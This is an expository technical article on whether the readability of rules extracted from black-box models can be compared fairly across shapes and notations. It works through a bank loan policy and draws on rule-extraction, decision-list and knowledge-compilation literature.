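# Comparing the readability of rules extracted from black-box models across notations

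## What are extracted rules, and what would a readability score have to do?

Rule extraction is a group of machine-learning techniques that turn an opaque trained model into rules people can read. The opaque model is usually called a black box because a person cannot tell from its internal parameters why it gives a particular output. Neural networks are the standard example. An extractor is an algorithm that takes a trained black box and returns rules that imitate it, such as "if income is above 30,000 and debt is below 10,000, approve the loan". Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) point out in their systematic review of the field, *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, that such rules must be able to make predictions themselves. A person or a program can therefore use them to study the black box, or in place of it.

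Sabbatini and Calegari (2022), in *Evaluation Metrics for Symbolic Knowledge Extracted from Machine Learning Black Boxes*, list three common indicators of how good a set of extracted rules is: predictive performance, completeness and readability.

Predictive performance is easy to compute by running the rules on a batch of cases and comparing their outputs with either the true answers or the black box's outputs. The second comparison measures the rules' fidelity. If the rules and the black box agree on 940 of 1,000 loan applications, fidelity is 94%. When the output is a number instead of a category, either comparison can use the average error or R², which equals 1 when two sets of numbers match perfectly.

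Completeness is the share of inputs for which the rules give an output. One can estimate it by counting the covered cases in a data set or by sampling points from the whole range of possible inputs. Sampling takes a lot of computing when there are many features, and when the data are sparse, many sampled points fall where no real case lies. Completeness matters because a single short rule can be perfectly accurate but useless if it covers very few cases.

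There is no such procedure for measuring readability, which is how little effort a person needs to understand and apply the rules. A program can't count that effort because it happens in the reader's mind. Conciseness, meaning how short the written rules are, is easy to count, but it is a different property, and the two can differ widely, as the following example shows.

### One loan policy in four shapes

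Suppose a bank's black-box model approves a small loan exactly when the applicant meets at least two of three conditions: yearly income above 30,000, existing debt below 10,000, and more than 2 years in the current job. The technical papers call each condition a literal.

The shape of a rule set is its overall layout. Here is the policy as an ordered list:

1. If income is above 30,000 and debt is below 10,000, approve.
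2. If income is at most 30,000 and debt is at least 10,000, refuse.
3. If the applicant has more than 2 years in the job, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. Rule 3 therefore applies only when rules 1 and 2 do not, although read alone it seems to grant a loan to anyone with a steady job. Sabbatini and Calegari point out that the fourth rule of an ordered list implicitly includes the negations of the three before it, and that the burden on the reader grows with the length of the list.

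In an unordered set, each rule stands on its own:

- Approve if income is above 30,000 and debt is below 10,000.
- Approve if income is above 30,000 and the applicant has more than 2 years in the job.
- Approve if debt is below 10,000 and the applicant has more than 2 years in the job.
- Refuse if income is at most 30,000 and debt is at least 10,000.
- Refuse if income is at most 30,000 and the applicant has at most 2 years in the job.
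- Refuse if debt is at least 10,000 and the applicant has at most 2 years in the job.

Several of these rules can apply to the same applicant, but when they do, they always give the same result. This set has six rules, compared with four in the ordered list, and no rule depends on another.

A decision tree puts a condition at each branching point and a decision at each end point, or leaf. Every path from the top to a leaf is one rule:

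- Income above 30,000?
  - Yes: debt below 10,000?
    - Yes: approve.
    - No: more than 2 years in the job?
      - Yes: approve.
      - No: refuse.
  - No: debt below 10,000?
    - Yes: more than 2 years in the job?
      - Yes: approve.
      - No: refuse.
    - No: refuse.

A decision table gives each rule a row. A dash marks a condition that makes no difference in that row.

| Income above 30,000 | Debt below 10,000 | More than 2 years in job | Decision |
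|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | – | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | – | refuse |

The six rows are the six paths of the tree. All four layouts give the same decision for every possible applicant.

### The same policy in different notations

Notation concerns the form of an individual rule's conditions and outputs. The rules so far have all been propositional, meaning that each condition compares one feature with constants. The three approving rules of the unordered set can be joined into one formula: "(income above 30,000 and debt below 10,000) or (income above 30,000 and more than 2 years in the job) or (debt below 10,000 and more than 2 years in the job)". Logicians call this layout disjunctive normal form (DNF), in which alternatives are joined by "or" and each alternative is a conjunction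 of simple conditions.

An M-of-N rule applies when at least M of its N conditions hold. The loan policy suits this notation because one line replaces three rules: "approve if at least 2 of these 3 hold: income above 30,000; debt below 10,000; more than 2 years in the job".

A fuzzy rule replaces the sharp thresholds with labels that hold to a degree between 0 and 1, as in "approve if income is high and debt is low". For example, "high" might hold to degree 0 up to an income of 25,000 and rise evenly to degree 1 at 35,000 and above, while "low" falls evenly from 1 at a debt of 5,000 to 0 at 15,000. An applicant with an income of 32,000 and a debt of 9,000 then has a high income to degree 0.7 and a low debt to degree 0.6. Under one common convention, the whole rule holds to the smaller of the two degrees, 0.6. The rule has eight words after "approve", but a reader who wants to apply it also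 needs the definitions of both labels and some arithmetic.

An oblique rule compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold, as in "approve if income − debt + 5,000 × years in job is above 35,000". This rule only approximates the original policy, though the two agree for many ordinary applicants. Someone with an income of 100,000, a debt of 50,000 and a job begun last week scores 50,000 and gets the loan, despite meeting only one of the three original conditions. The fuzzy rule is also an approximation, because it departs from the original near its thresholds and leaves out the job altogether.

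A rule's output can be a constant or a formula. "Approve" is a constant output, and so is "set the credit limit at 10,000". A formula output computes the answer from the features, as in "if income is above 30,000 and debt is below 10,000, set the credit limit at 0.3 × income − 0.5 × debt". This rule also gives a limit of 10,000 to someone with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 4,000. It gives 18,000 to someone who earns 60,000 and owes nothing, whereas constant outputs would need another rule to do the same. Sabbatini and Calegari explain the trade-off as one in which constants divide a smooth quantity into steps, and many rules are needed to make the steps small.

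### How common each form is

Ciatto and colleagues classify 132 extractors published between 1984 and 2023. By a count from their summary table, at least 82 return lists and at least 23 return trees. They mention decision tables as less common. Three methods return knowledge graphs, which are networks of statements that each link a subject to an object. These are barely relevant to a policy like the bank's. The table does not separate ordered lists from unordered ones, although the two read very differently.

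About 98 of the 132 extractors produce propositional rules, and 88 of those produce only propositional rules. Around 24 produce fuzzy rules, 8 produce M-of-N rules and 6 produce oblique rules. An extractor that mixes notations is counted under each. The classification does not distinguish rules that output a constant from rules that output a formula. These figures count published methods and do not measure how many people use each one.

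Comparison across notations matters even though propositional rules dominate. In more than half of the possible pairs of the 132 extractors, at least one can produce something other than propositional rules.

Notations differ partly because of how the extraction algorithms work. Ciatto and colleagues suggest that propositional rules are popular because an extractor can build them by handling one feature at a time. Some extractors that analyse the internals of neural networks tend to produce M-of-N rules, arguably because a neuron adds up many inputs in much the same way as an M-of-N rule adds up conditions. On this account, the notation is used mainly because it suits the algorithm, and it may or may not suit the reader.

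### From a call for definitions to a claim of impossibility

Researchers have wanted an objective measure of readability for at least three decades. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, recall that Yves Kodratoff called interpretability ill-defined in 1994 and urged researchers to find objective definitions of comprehensibility. They judged that not much had changed since. In 1995, Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle published a survey of rule extraction from neural networks that still shapes the field's vocabulary. Ciatto and colleagues draw on it to divide extractors into "decompositional" ones, which inspect the black box's internal parameters, and "pedagogical" ones, which only query it for outputs. This division classifies the algorithms but doesn't rank the rules they produce.

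In 2022, Sabbatini and Calegari split the ranking problem into two levels. The macrolevel covers the shape of the whole rule set and its number of rules. The microlevel covers the kind of conditions in a single rule and how many variables, constants and comparisons it contains. They consider the macrolevel manageable because lists, trees and tables convert into one another, and there they would prefer the rule set with fewer rules. They consider the microlevel harder, writing that for the notations inside rules "it is not possible to convert the various formats into a canonical, comparable notation", and they conclude that scoring single rules remains a major open issue.

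Taken literally, the sentence is too strong, because at least one conversion exists. The 2-of-3 loan rule and its DNF version above are the same rule. Sabbatini and Calegari also rate fuzzy, oblique and M-of-N rules as harder to read than plain ones, but they say openly that this is their opinion, and they tested no readers for their discussion paper.

The first level also depends on the second, because the notation used inside the rules changes how many rules are needed. The whole loan policy takes two rules with an M-of-N condition (approve if at least 2 of 3 conditions hold, otherwise refuse), but it took four or six in propositional form. Anyone who prefers fewer rules at the first level has therefore already favoured the denser notation before looking at the second.

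### Who needs a score

The first user of a readability score is someone choosing between extractors. Sabbatini and Calegari, for example, trained a black box to predict movements of the Istanbul stock exchange from seven other market indices, then applied several extractors to it. CART, a classic algorithm for growing decision trees, was limited to six leaves and returned six rules with constant outputs and an R² of 0.78 against the black box. CReEPy returned two rules and reached 0.93. Its first rule checks that two indices lie within given intervals, then computes the answer as a weighted sum of five indices, with weights such as 0.63 and −0.05. Its second rule gives a constant for everything else.

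Both rule sets cover every case, and CReEPy's has the higher fidelity, but which is easier to read may depend on the reader. A trader with a calculator might prefer the set of two rules, while someone who wants to see at a glance what happens when European markets fall might well prefer the set of six. Sabbatini and Calegari have no readability score for comparing the two sets, and they say that without one it is impracticable to decide such cases automatically.

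A readability score could also be used by a program that tunes an extractor. The program tries many settings, such as the maximum number of leaves in a tree, scores each result and keeps the best. No person judges how readable each result is, so if the score covers only fidelity and completeness, the program may accept many more rules for a small gain in fidelity. Sabbatini and Calegari suggest multiplying three numbers, one each for readability, fidelity and completeness, after weighting them for the task. A ranking is enough to pick the more readable of two rule sets, but multiplying readability by fidelity requires a readability score in which the size of the differences is also meaningful.

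### Three demands on a canonical measure

A canonical measure of readability would have to be a single score that is valid for every notation, that all parties can apply, and that tracks readers' effort.

A readability score must put all notations on one scale. A score that compares propositional rules only with each other, and fuzzy rules only with each other, doesn't help in choosing between CART and CReEPy.

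A readability score must not reward cosmetic rewriting, meaning a change to the text that leaves the reader's work the same. Suppose the bank also looked at occupation. "Occupation is nurse or occupation is teacher" and "occupation is in {nurse, teacher}" require the same two comparisons, and Sabbatini and Calegari see no substantial difference in readability between the two forms. But the first mentions the feature twice and the second once, so a score that counts mentions would rate the second as more readable. A human judge would disregard this difference, but a tuning program keeps whatever scores best, so it would exploit gains in score that don't make the rules easier to read.

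Finally, a readability score must agree with readers' effort, and checking this takes evidence from actual readers. Fürnkranz and colleagues give a testable definition, in which one model is more comprehensible than another for a given task if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. Other researchers they cite timed people as they inspected or applied a rule. Mistakes and times may rank rules differently, and either may depend on who is reading. Both are still closer to effort than asking people which rule they find convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked roughly that in a crowdsourcing study, with nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 participants. They found no general preference for shorter rules, and a preference for longer ones in two of four domains. But they were measuring plausibility, and people can find a long rule convincing even if they would struggle to apply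 it.

The last requirement nearly implies the second, since a score that tracked effort perfectly would ignore any rewriting that doesn't change how hard the rule is to read. They are still worth separating because checking a score against readers takes an experiment, while scoring two versions of the same rule by hand is enough to catch a score that rewards cosmetic changes.

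## Can lists, trees and tables be converted into one another fairly?

Sabbatini and Calegari argue that lists, trees and tables can be compared because any tree, table or ordered list can be converted into an unordered list that makes the same predictions with the same number of rules.

A tree or table can be converted into a list of rules because each path or row is already a rule. Every case fits exactly one path of a tree, so the order of the rules taken from a tree doesn't matter.

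Ordered lists are harder to convert because each later rule must explicitly include the negations of the earlier rules, which the list leaves implicit. Sabbatini and Calegari accept that this makes the rules more complex, but hold that the number of rules stays the same.

The bank's loan policy casts doubt on whether conversion is fair. The policy took four rules as an ordered list and six as an unordered set, which is the minimum for an unordered set of plain rules. Any of three pairs of conditions is enough for approval, any of three pairs of failures is enough for refusal, and each of these six pairs needs its own rule.

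### Unfolding an ordered list

A slightly larger example shows where the extra rules come from. It is a worked example and not a published result, but it is small enough to check by hand. The letters a to f stand for six unrelated conditions:

1. If a and b, yes.
2. Otherwise, if c and d, no.
3. Otherwise, if e and f, yes.
4. Otherwise, no.

The first rule can stay as it is. The second needs the extra condition "not (a and b)", which is true if a fails or if b fails. A plain conjunction cannot express that "or", so the second rule splits into two: "if c and d and not a, no" and "if c and d and not b, no". The third rule has to exclude two earlier pairs, each of which can fail in two ways, so it splits into four. The last rule has to exclude three pairs, so it splits into eight. The total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 rules, and the number of written conditions rises from 6 to 48.

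Some of that length is avoidable. The third rule doesn't need to exclude "a and b", for example, because both rules give the same answer. If rules with the same answer may overlap, nine are enough:

- Three rules answer yes: "a and b", "e and f and not c", and "e and f and not d".
- Two rules answer no when c and d hold: one requires that a fails, the other that b fails.
- Four rules answer no when one of a and b fails together with one of e and f.

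These nine rules contain 22 conditions, and no smaller set of plain rules gives the same answers. The gap widens quickly for longer lists. A list that alternates between yes and no over ten such pairs, with a default at the end, has 11 entries. Unfolding it entry by entry gives 2,047 rules, and even the smallest set of overlapping rules has 125.

The count stays at four only if a single rule may contain "not (a and b)". The last rule then reads "if not (a and b) and not (c and d) and not (e and f), no". But Sabbatini and Calegari describe a rule's precondition as a conjunction, or less often a disjunction, of simple conditions, and this precondition is a conjunction of disjunctions. Their claim about shapes therefore depends on which notation the rules may use, and they consider notation the unsolved part of the problem.

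The claim does hold for lists with one condition per entry. "Not a" is as simple as "a", so no rule has to be split, although the later rules still get longer.

*Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) introduced ordered lists of this kind to machine learning. It describes them as a general pattern with exceptions, in which the exceptions come first and the more general rules later. The lists are compact because an exception stated once applies to every rule below it, whereas in an unordered set, every rule that the exception affects has to repeat it.

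One of Rivest's theorems implies that this lengthening is sometimes unavoidable. Some lists with at most k conditions in each entry have no equivalent set of unordered rules with at most k conditions each, whether the rules cover the yes cases or the no cases. Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, found that Rivest's proof relied on a false claim, but they proved a stronger theorem that implies his result. In the list above, for example, each entry has at most two conditions, but in the unordered version some yes rules and some no rules need three.

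### Turning rules into a tree

A tree for a yes-or-no question is easy to turn into an ordered list. Rivest's method is to write one entry for each leaf labelled yes, then add a default of no. No entry is longer than the longest path in the tree.

The opposite conversion, from a list to a tree, can produce a much larger model. The policy "yes if a and b, or if c and d" takes two rules and a default as an ordered list. A tree that tests one condition at a time might test a first, then b if a holds, and answer yes if both hold. If either fails, the tree still has to test c and d. Those tests are needed on two separate branches, so they appear twice, with three leaves each time, and the whole tree has seven leaves.

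Each additional pair of conditions roughly doubles the tree, because the first pair can fail in two ways and each failure needs its own copy of the rest. With k pairs the tree has 2^(k+1) − 1 leaves, which is 15 for three pairs and 2,047 for ten. Testing the conditions in a different order doesn't help. The numbers are the same for the unfolded lists, because both formats have to write out each way in which a pair can fail.

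*Learning DNF by Decision Trees* (Pagallo, 1989) calls the repetition of tests within a tree the replication problem. For its example, "x1 and x2, or x3 and x4 and x5", the smallest tree needs eight tests because the three tests of the second alternative appear twice. If a single branching point can test "x1 and x2" together, the duplication disappears. If another can test "x3 and x4 and x5" together, two branching points are enough. The size of a tree, like the length of an unfolded list, therefore depends on what counts as one condition.

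Pagallo's algorithm FRINGE uses this to learn smaller trees. It grows an ordinary tree, joins the last two tests before each yes leaf into a new condition, then grows another tree with these combined conditions available. It repeats this until it finds no new combinations or reaches a limit on their number. In one experiment, the target was a DNF formula with ten alternatives, and FRINGE's final tree had ten branching points, each testing exactly one alternative. Such a tree differs from an ordered list only in layout. Rivest had described the same trade-off two years earlier, noting that lists have a simpler structure than trees but allow more complex tests at each step.

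The problem extends beyond hand-picked examples. In *Boolean Feature Discovery in Empirical Learning*, Pagallo and Haussler (1990) state that a concept with a short description may have no small decision tree when each branching point tests a single original feature. Comparing rules by number of leaves can therefore make simple logic look complicated just because an extractor wrote it as a tree.

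### Unnecessary conditions on tree paths

Trees can also make individual rules longer than necessary, because a path includes every test on the way to a leaf, even tests that don't affect the answer there.

One path in the loan tree approves applicants with an income above 30,000, a debt of at least 10,000 and more than 2 years in the job. The high debt doesn't help the applicant. It is on the path only because the tree tested debt before time in the job.

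Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give several methods for finding such conditions. The simplest compares a path with every path that leads to a different answer, and keeps enough conditions to rule out each of them. The loan tree has three refusing paths:

- Income above 30,000, debt at least 10,000, at most 2 years in the job. Only the job condition rules this path out.
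- Income at most 30,000, debt below 10,000, at most 2 years in the job. Any of the three conditions rules it out.
- Income at most 30,000, debt at least 10,000. Only the income condition rules it out.

Income and job are therefore enough, so the debt condition can be removed. The same check removes one condition from each of four paths in the loan tree and none from the other two. The total falls from 16 conditions to 12, and the result is the unordered set of six rules given earlier for this policy.

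Izza and colleagues found the same thing in trees designed to be as small as possible. In one published tree, learned from tic-tac-toe positions by an algorithm for "optimal sparse" trees, one path tests five squares. If x holds the bottom-right and top-right squares, the tree's output is the same whatever the other three contain, so 60% of the path is redundant. Across the published optimal sparse trees they examined, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained at least one unnecessary feature. In some trees learned from more complex data, the unnecessary features outnumbered the needed ones by more than seven to one.

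The share of redundant paths varies a great deal with the data. With Interpretable AI, a commercial tree learner, 86% of the 22 paths were redundant in a tree for a data set about cars, compared with 1% of 64 paths for recognising letters and none of 61 for handwritten digits. The share also varies with the learner. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, compares two learners that both reached 100% accuracy on a data set of 8,124 mushrooms. One produced a tree with 20 paths, 80% of them redundant, and the other a tree with 12 paths, half of them redundant.

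Better learning algorithms can't eliminate redundant conditions from every decision tree. Suppose the answer is yes when at least one of m conditions holds. Izza and colleagues prove that every accurate tree for this rule has a path with m conditions when one would be enough. Whatever order the tree tests them in, it reaches the last condition only after the other m − 1 have failed, and if the last one holds, those failures are irrelevant. The researchers also prove that a tree's paths have no redundant conditions only if the tree corresponds to a minimal set of plain rules that never overlap, and they argue that few real problems have this form.

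The effect on readability is less clear. Izza and colleagues equate interpretability with short explanations, which is an assumption about readers, not a finding. A clerk who uses the loan tree to decide one application still has to check the debt, because the answer determines which branch to follow next. An applicant who asks why the bank approved her needs only the two conditions that mattered. The shortened rules also lose a useful property of the tree, which is that each applicant follows only one path. An applicant who meets all three conditions satisfies three separate approval rules in the unordered set.

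Comparing a tree with a set of rules also requires deciding whether to simplify the tree first. Pagallo describes Ross Quinlan's 1987 method, which turns every path into a rule and then removes irrelevant conditions. This can change the number of rules as well as their length. In the seven-leaf tree for "a and b, or c and d", two of the three yes paths shrink to the same rule, "c and d", so seven rules become six. Sabbatini and Calegari want a score that penalises both redundant conditions and conditions left implicit in the order of a list, which they illustrate with their stock-exchange rules. That seems reasonable, but it means rule sets need scoring after simplification, when the number of rules may no longer equal the number of leaves.

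### Which comparisons are safe

Converting both rule sets to a common form doesn't remove the difficulty, because the result of the comparison can depend on the form chosen. Suppose a second extractor gives the bank a different policy: approve if income is above 30,000 and debt is below 10,000, or if the applicant has been in the job for more than 2 years and owns a home. The table gives the fewest rules each policy needs when the conditions within a rule can be joined only by "and". The unordered sets include rules for refusal as well as approval.

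| Policy | Ordered list | Unordered set | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 3 conditions | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Either of two pairs | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The second policy is shorter as a list, the first is shorter as a tree, and the two are equal as unordered sets.

Comparing the number of rules in a tree and in a table made from it is fair, because each leaf becomes one row. Comparing two trees, or two ordered lists, is also fair if both allow the same kinds of conditions and have been simplified in the same way. The result then holds for that shape. If one rule set is smaller than another as a list, as a tree and as a table, the choice of shape can't explain the difference.

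The number of entries in an ordered list can't safely be compared with the number of leaves in a tree or rules in an unordered set. A list can be shorter because of its order, but its readers have to keep track of the earlier entries. Only experiments with readers, not conversion between notations, can show how much effort this takes. Until then, the fairest procedure is to choose the notation the bank's staff will actually use, convert both policies to it, and compare them in that form.

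## Why does rewriting single rules into one notation not give a fair comparison?

Rules arranged in a common shape can still use different notations. Rewriting them all in plain propositional conditions and counting those conditions works badly, for reasons that depend on the notation. M-of-N rules have exact plain versions, but these can be enormous. Plain rules can only approximate oblique conditions and formula outputs, so the count depends on how much error one accepts. Fuzzy rules lose their degrees of membership when rewritten this way.

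### M-of-N rules have exact translations of very different lengths

An M-of-N rule fires when at least M of its N conditions hold, so its DNF needs one conjunction for each possible group of M conditions. The number of groups is the binomial coefficient C(N,M), and each conjunction contains M conditions. The DNF of the bank's 2-of-3 rule therefore has 3 conjunctions and 6 conditions. Sabbatini and Calegari give a 4-of-9 rule as an example that people would find hard to understand. Its DNF has 126 conjunctions and 504 conditions. All 126 conjunctions are needed, because someone who meets exactly four of the nine conditions satisfies only the conjunction of those four.

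A decision tree for the same rule can stop as soon as four conditions have held or six have failed. It has C(N+1,M) leaves, which is 210 here, and no tree that tests one condition at a time has fewer. But the rule can also be written as one short inequality: it fires when the sum of the conditions, each scored 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, is at least 4. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, point out that every M-of-N rule is therefore a simple perceptron, an artificial neuron that adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold.

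These counts are calculated from the definitions, not measured in published studies, but one published example agrees with the formula for trees. Rosenberg, Brubaker and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas*, trained a decision tree on data labelled by a 3-of-5 rule. The tree had 19 tests and therefore 20 leaves, which equals C(6,3).

They also translated the rule into conjunctive normal form (CNF), the mirror image of DNF, in which "and" joins groups of alternatives. Their version has 13 groups and 29 conditions. It uses 11 variables, although the rule has only five features, because the encoding adds helper variables that keep a running count. The shortest CNF without helpers has 30 conditions, so the helpers save only one condition here, but they matter more for longer rules. According to *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011), a survey of logical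 encodings, "at least k" conditions can be exponentially shorter than ordinary logical formulas that introduce no new variables. A fair conversion would therefore also need a policy on helper variables, which shorten the text but give the reader more quantities to track.

The choice of target can even reverse a ranking, as these calculated sizes show.

| Rule | Conjunctions in DNF | Conditions in DNF | Leaves in smallest tree | Variables in inequality |
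|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-9 | 126 | 504 | 210 | 9 |
| 5-of-9 | 126 | 630 | 252 | 9 |
| 8-of-10 | 45 | 360 | 165 | 10 |
| 4-of-10 | 210 | 840 | 330 | 10 |

The rule 8-of-10 looks simpler than 5-of-9 in DNF or as a tree, but more complex as an inequality, because it has ten variables instead of nine. Both translations are exact, so there is no logical reason to prefer either ranking.

Sabbatini and Calegari suggest that M-of-N rules become less readable as M or N grows, and that 5-of-9 and 4-of-10 are therefore hard to rank. DNF length does rank them, in favour of 5-of-9, but it doesn't always grow with M. For nine conditions, it is 9 when M is 1, rises to 630 when M is 5, and falls back to 9 when M is 9. Rosenberg and colleagues, however, included "at least" conditions in their formulas because they consider checklists, such as lists of medical symptoms, highly interpretable. Neither group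 tested its view on readers.

Rewriting rules as inequalities isn't neutral either, because the same rule can be written as many different inequalities. Suppose the bank gives 2 points for sufficient income, 3 for low debt and 4 for time in the job, and approves at 5 points. Any two conditions reach 5 and no single one does, so this is the 2-of-3 rule again. A reader could easily conclude that time in the job counts twice as much as income, when all three conditions count equally.

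### Oblique conditions turn into staircases

The points system above can be translated exactly into a finite set of plain rules because it adds up yes/no answers, which have only finitely many combinations. This isn't possible for an oblique condition over continuous features such as income and debt.

If two features x and y lie between 0 and 1, the condition "x + y is at most 1" holds on and below a diagonal of the unit square. The region described by a plain rule must be a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, so a set of plain rules can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

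We can cut the square into n vertical strips of equal width and write one rule for each. With four strips, the second rule is "if x is between 0.25 and 0.5 and y is at most 0.625, yes". Any case that no rule covers gets a no. Within each strip the diagonal drops by 1/n, and the best horizontal cut crosses it halfway. The wrong answers in each strip form two triangles, each 1/(2n) wide and 1/(2n) high, with an area of 1/(8n²). There are 2n triangles in total, so if the cases are spread evenly over the square, the rules misclassify 1/(4n) of them.

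Reducing the error to 5% therefore takes 5 rules, reducing it to 1% takes 25, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 250. Strips of unequal width do slightly better, but an error of 1% still takes 25 rules. More features require more rules. If the unit cube is cut into square columns in the same way, approximating "x + y + z is at most 1" with an error of 1% takes 136 rules.

The number of plain rules therefore depends on the accepted error and the data as well as on the oblique rule. Suppose one extractor returns this oblique rule and another returns ten plain rules. The oblique rule wins the comparison if a 5% error is accepted, because it then counts as five plain rules, but loses at 1%, where it counts as 25. These counts also assume evenly spread cases. If few applicants are near the diagonal, a coarse staircase misclassifies few of them, so fewer plain rules are needed for the same error.

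Converting in the opposite direction avoids the error, because "income is above 30,000" is already a condition on a weighted sum in which income has a weight of 1 and every other feature has a weight of 0. One could therefore count every condition as oblique. But a sum of five features with decimal weights would then count the same as a single comparison, and the score was meant to measure that difference.

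### Formula outputs turn into steps

Replacing a formula output with constants causes the same kind of error. In the earlier example, the bank's credit limit is 0.3 × income − 0.5 × debt, for incomes from 30,000 to 60,000 and debts from 0 to 10,000. The bank wants constant limits that stay within 500 of the formula's output.

Each constant can then cover a range of limits only 1,000 wide. The limit varies by 9,000 across the full range of incomes and by 5,000 across the full range of debts. The even grid with the fewest cells has 18 income bands and 10 debt bands, so one rule with a formula becomes 180 rules with constants. If the bank accepted errors of 1,000, there would be 45 rules.

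The stock-exchange experiment by Sabbatini and Calegari shows a similar loss in practice. When they restricted CReEPy to constant outputs, it returned seven rules instead of two, and its R² against the black box fell from 0.93 to 0.16. Some of this loss comes from the way CReEPy divides the data, since CART reached 0.78 with six constants. But even with ten constants, CART reached only 0.85.

The black box in those runs was a linear regression, which is a weighted sum, so formula outputs had an obvious advantage. GridREx, another extractor with formula outputs, matched it with a single rule and an R² of 1.00. Sabbatini and Calegari repeated the experiment with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. This time, CART's six rules with constant outputs and CReEPy's seven rules with formula outputs both reached an R² of 0.90. The accuracy lost by switching to constants therefore depends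 on the black box as well as on the notation.

### Fuzzy rules lose their degrees

Fuzzy labels look easier to convert because a threshold can replace each label. The earlier label "high income" rose from degree 0 at 25,000 to degree 1 at 35,000, so cutting it at degree 0.5 gives "income is above 30,000".

This cut treats incomes of 30,100 and 60,000 alike, although their degrees are 0.51 and 1. It also separates 29,900 from 30,100, although their degrees differ by only 0.02. A loan officer could use the degrees to find borderline applicants and review them again, but the converted rule omits the degrees.

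More is lost when two rules fire together. Suppose the bank has these two:

- If income is high, set the credit limit at 10,000.
- If income is not high, set the credit limit at 2,000.

The degree of "not high" is 1 minus the degree of "high". In one common type of fuzzy system, the output is the average of the rules' outputs, weighted by these degrees. An income of 32,000 is "high" to degree 0.7 and "not high" to degree 0.3, so both rules apply and the limit is 0.7 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 2,000 = 7,600. After thresholding, only the first rule applies and the limit is 10,000. At an income of 29,000, the limit is 5,200 under the fuzzy rules and 2,000 under the thresholded ones.

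This pair can be translated exactly if rules are allowed to output formulas. The limit is 2,000 up to an income of 25,000, then 0.8 × income − 18,000 up to 35,000, and 10,000 above that. These three rules reproduce every limit, but they omit the word "high" and the idea that an income can be high to a degree. A reader who has to compute a limit may prefer the formula, while one who wants the gist may prefer the two fuzzy rules.

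When a rule has two labels, even its exact translation can't be written in propositional notation. The rule "approve if income is high and debt is low" holds to the smaller of the degrees to which its two conditions hold. Where both degrees are between 0 and 1, "high income" has the smaller degree exactly when income + debt is below 40,000. A rule set that reproduces the rule's degree has to test this sum, which is an oblique condition, so converting it to plain rules again requires a staircase approximation.

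### Canonical forms do exist for yes/no features

Sabbatini and Calegari state that the notations have no canonical form to convert into. This is true for plain rules meant to reproduce oblique conditions over continuous features, but false for yes/no features. For these, logicians have several canonical forms, in which equivalent rules are written identically. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares more than a dozen logical formats, two of which are relevant here.

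One is the list of all prime implicants. An implicant is a conjunction of conditions that guarantees a yes, and it is prime if dropping any condition would break the guarantee. The loan rule has three prime implicants, one for each pair of conditions. The 2-of-3 line, its DNF and the points system with 2, 3 and 4 points all produce the same list.

The other is an ordered binary decision diagram, which tests features in a fixed order. One can build it from a decision tree that follows this order by merging identical branches and deleting tests that do not affect the result. In the loan tree, the two tests of time in the job merge into one, leaving four tests instead of five. Equivalent rules produce the same diagram for that order, whatever their original notation.

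Canonical forms can also cover features with more than two values. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) uses formulas over features with any finite number of values. A single condition can allow a set of values, so "occupation is nurse or teacher" counts as one condition. Rules that compare income with a threshold also fit, because a rule set contains only finitely many thresholds and one can treat the bands between them as values.

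However, a canonical form is not always short. The rule "approve homeowners with a high income, and approve non-owners with a guarantor" has a third prime implicant, "high income and a guarantor", because such an applicant gets the loan whether or not she owns a home. The canonical list has to include it, although a person would leave it out as redundant. Darwiche and Marquis show that for some DNF formulas the number of prime implicants grows exponentially.

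The diagram's size depends on the order in which it tests features. Suppose a bank approves an application only if ten yes/no answers on the form match the ten answers in its records. A diagram that compares the answers pair by pair has 30 tests. One that tests all ten form answers before any of the records has 3,069, because it needs a separate branch for every combination of form answers. Darwiche and Marquis use this type of rule to show that a poor order can make a diagram exponentially larger. Each diagram is canonical for its own order, so someone still has to choose an order before using diagram size as a score.

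### No format is shortest for every rule

Darwiche and Marquis compare formats by succinctness. Format A is at least as succinct as format B if every formula in B has an equivalent in A whose size is at most some fixed polynomial of the original size. This definition allows a translation to square the size of a formula, but not to double it with every added feature.

By this standard, neither DNF nor CNF is at least as succinct as the other. Suppose an applicant must meet ten requirements, each by supplying either of two documents. The CNF has ten groups of two alternatives, or 20 conditions. The DNF must list every acceptable combination of documents, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conjunctions of ten conditions each. The rule for refusing applicants is shorter in DNF. It has ten conjunctions, each met when both documents for one requirement are missing, whereas the CNF has 1,024 groups of ten alternatives.

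Rewriting every rule as a decision diagram isn't fair either, because which notation is shorter depends on the rule. A rule that is true when an odd number of ten conditions hold has a diagram with 19 tests, while its DNF has 512 conjunctions of ten conditions. But Darwiche and Marquis also give a family of rules, about connections within networks, for which the DNF stays fairly small and the diagram grows exponentially, whatever order the conditions are tested in.

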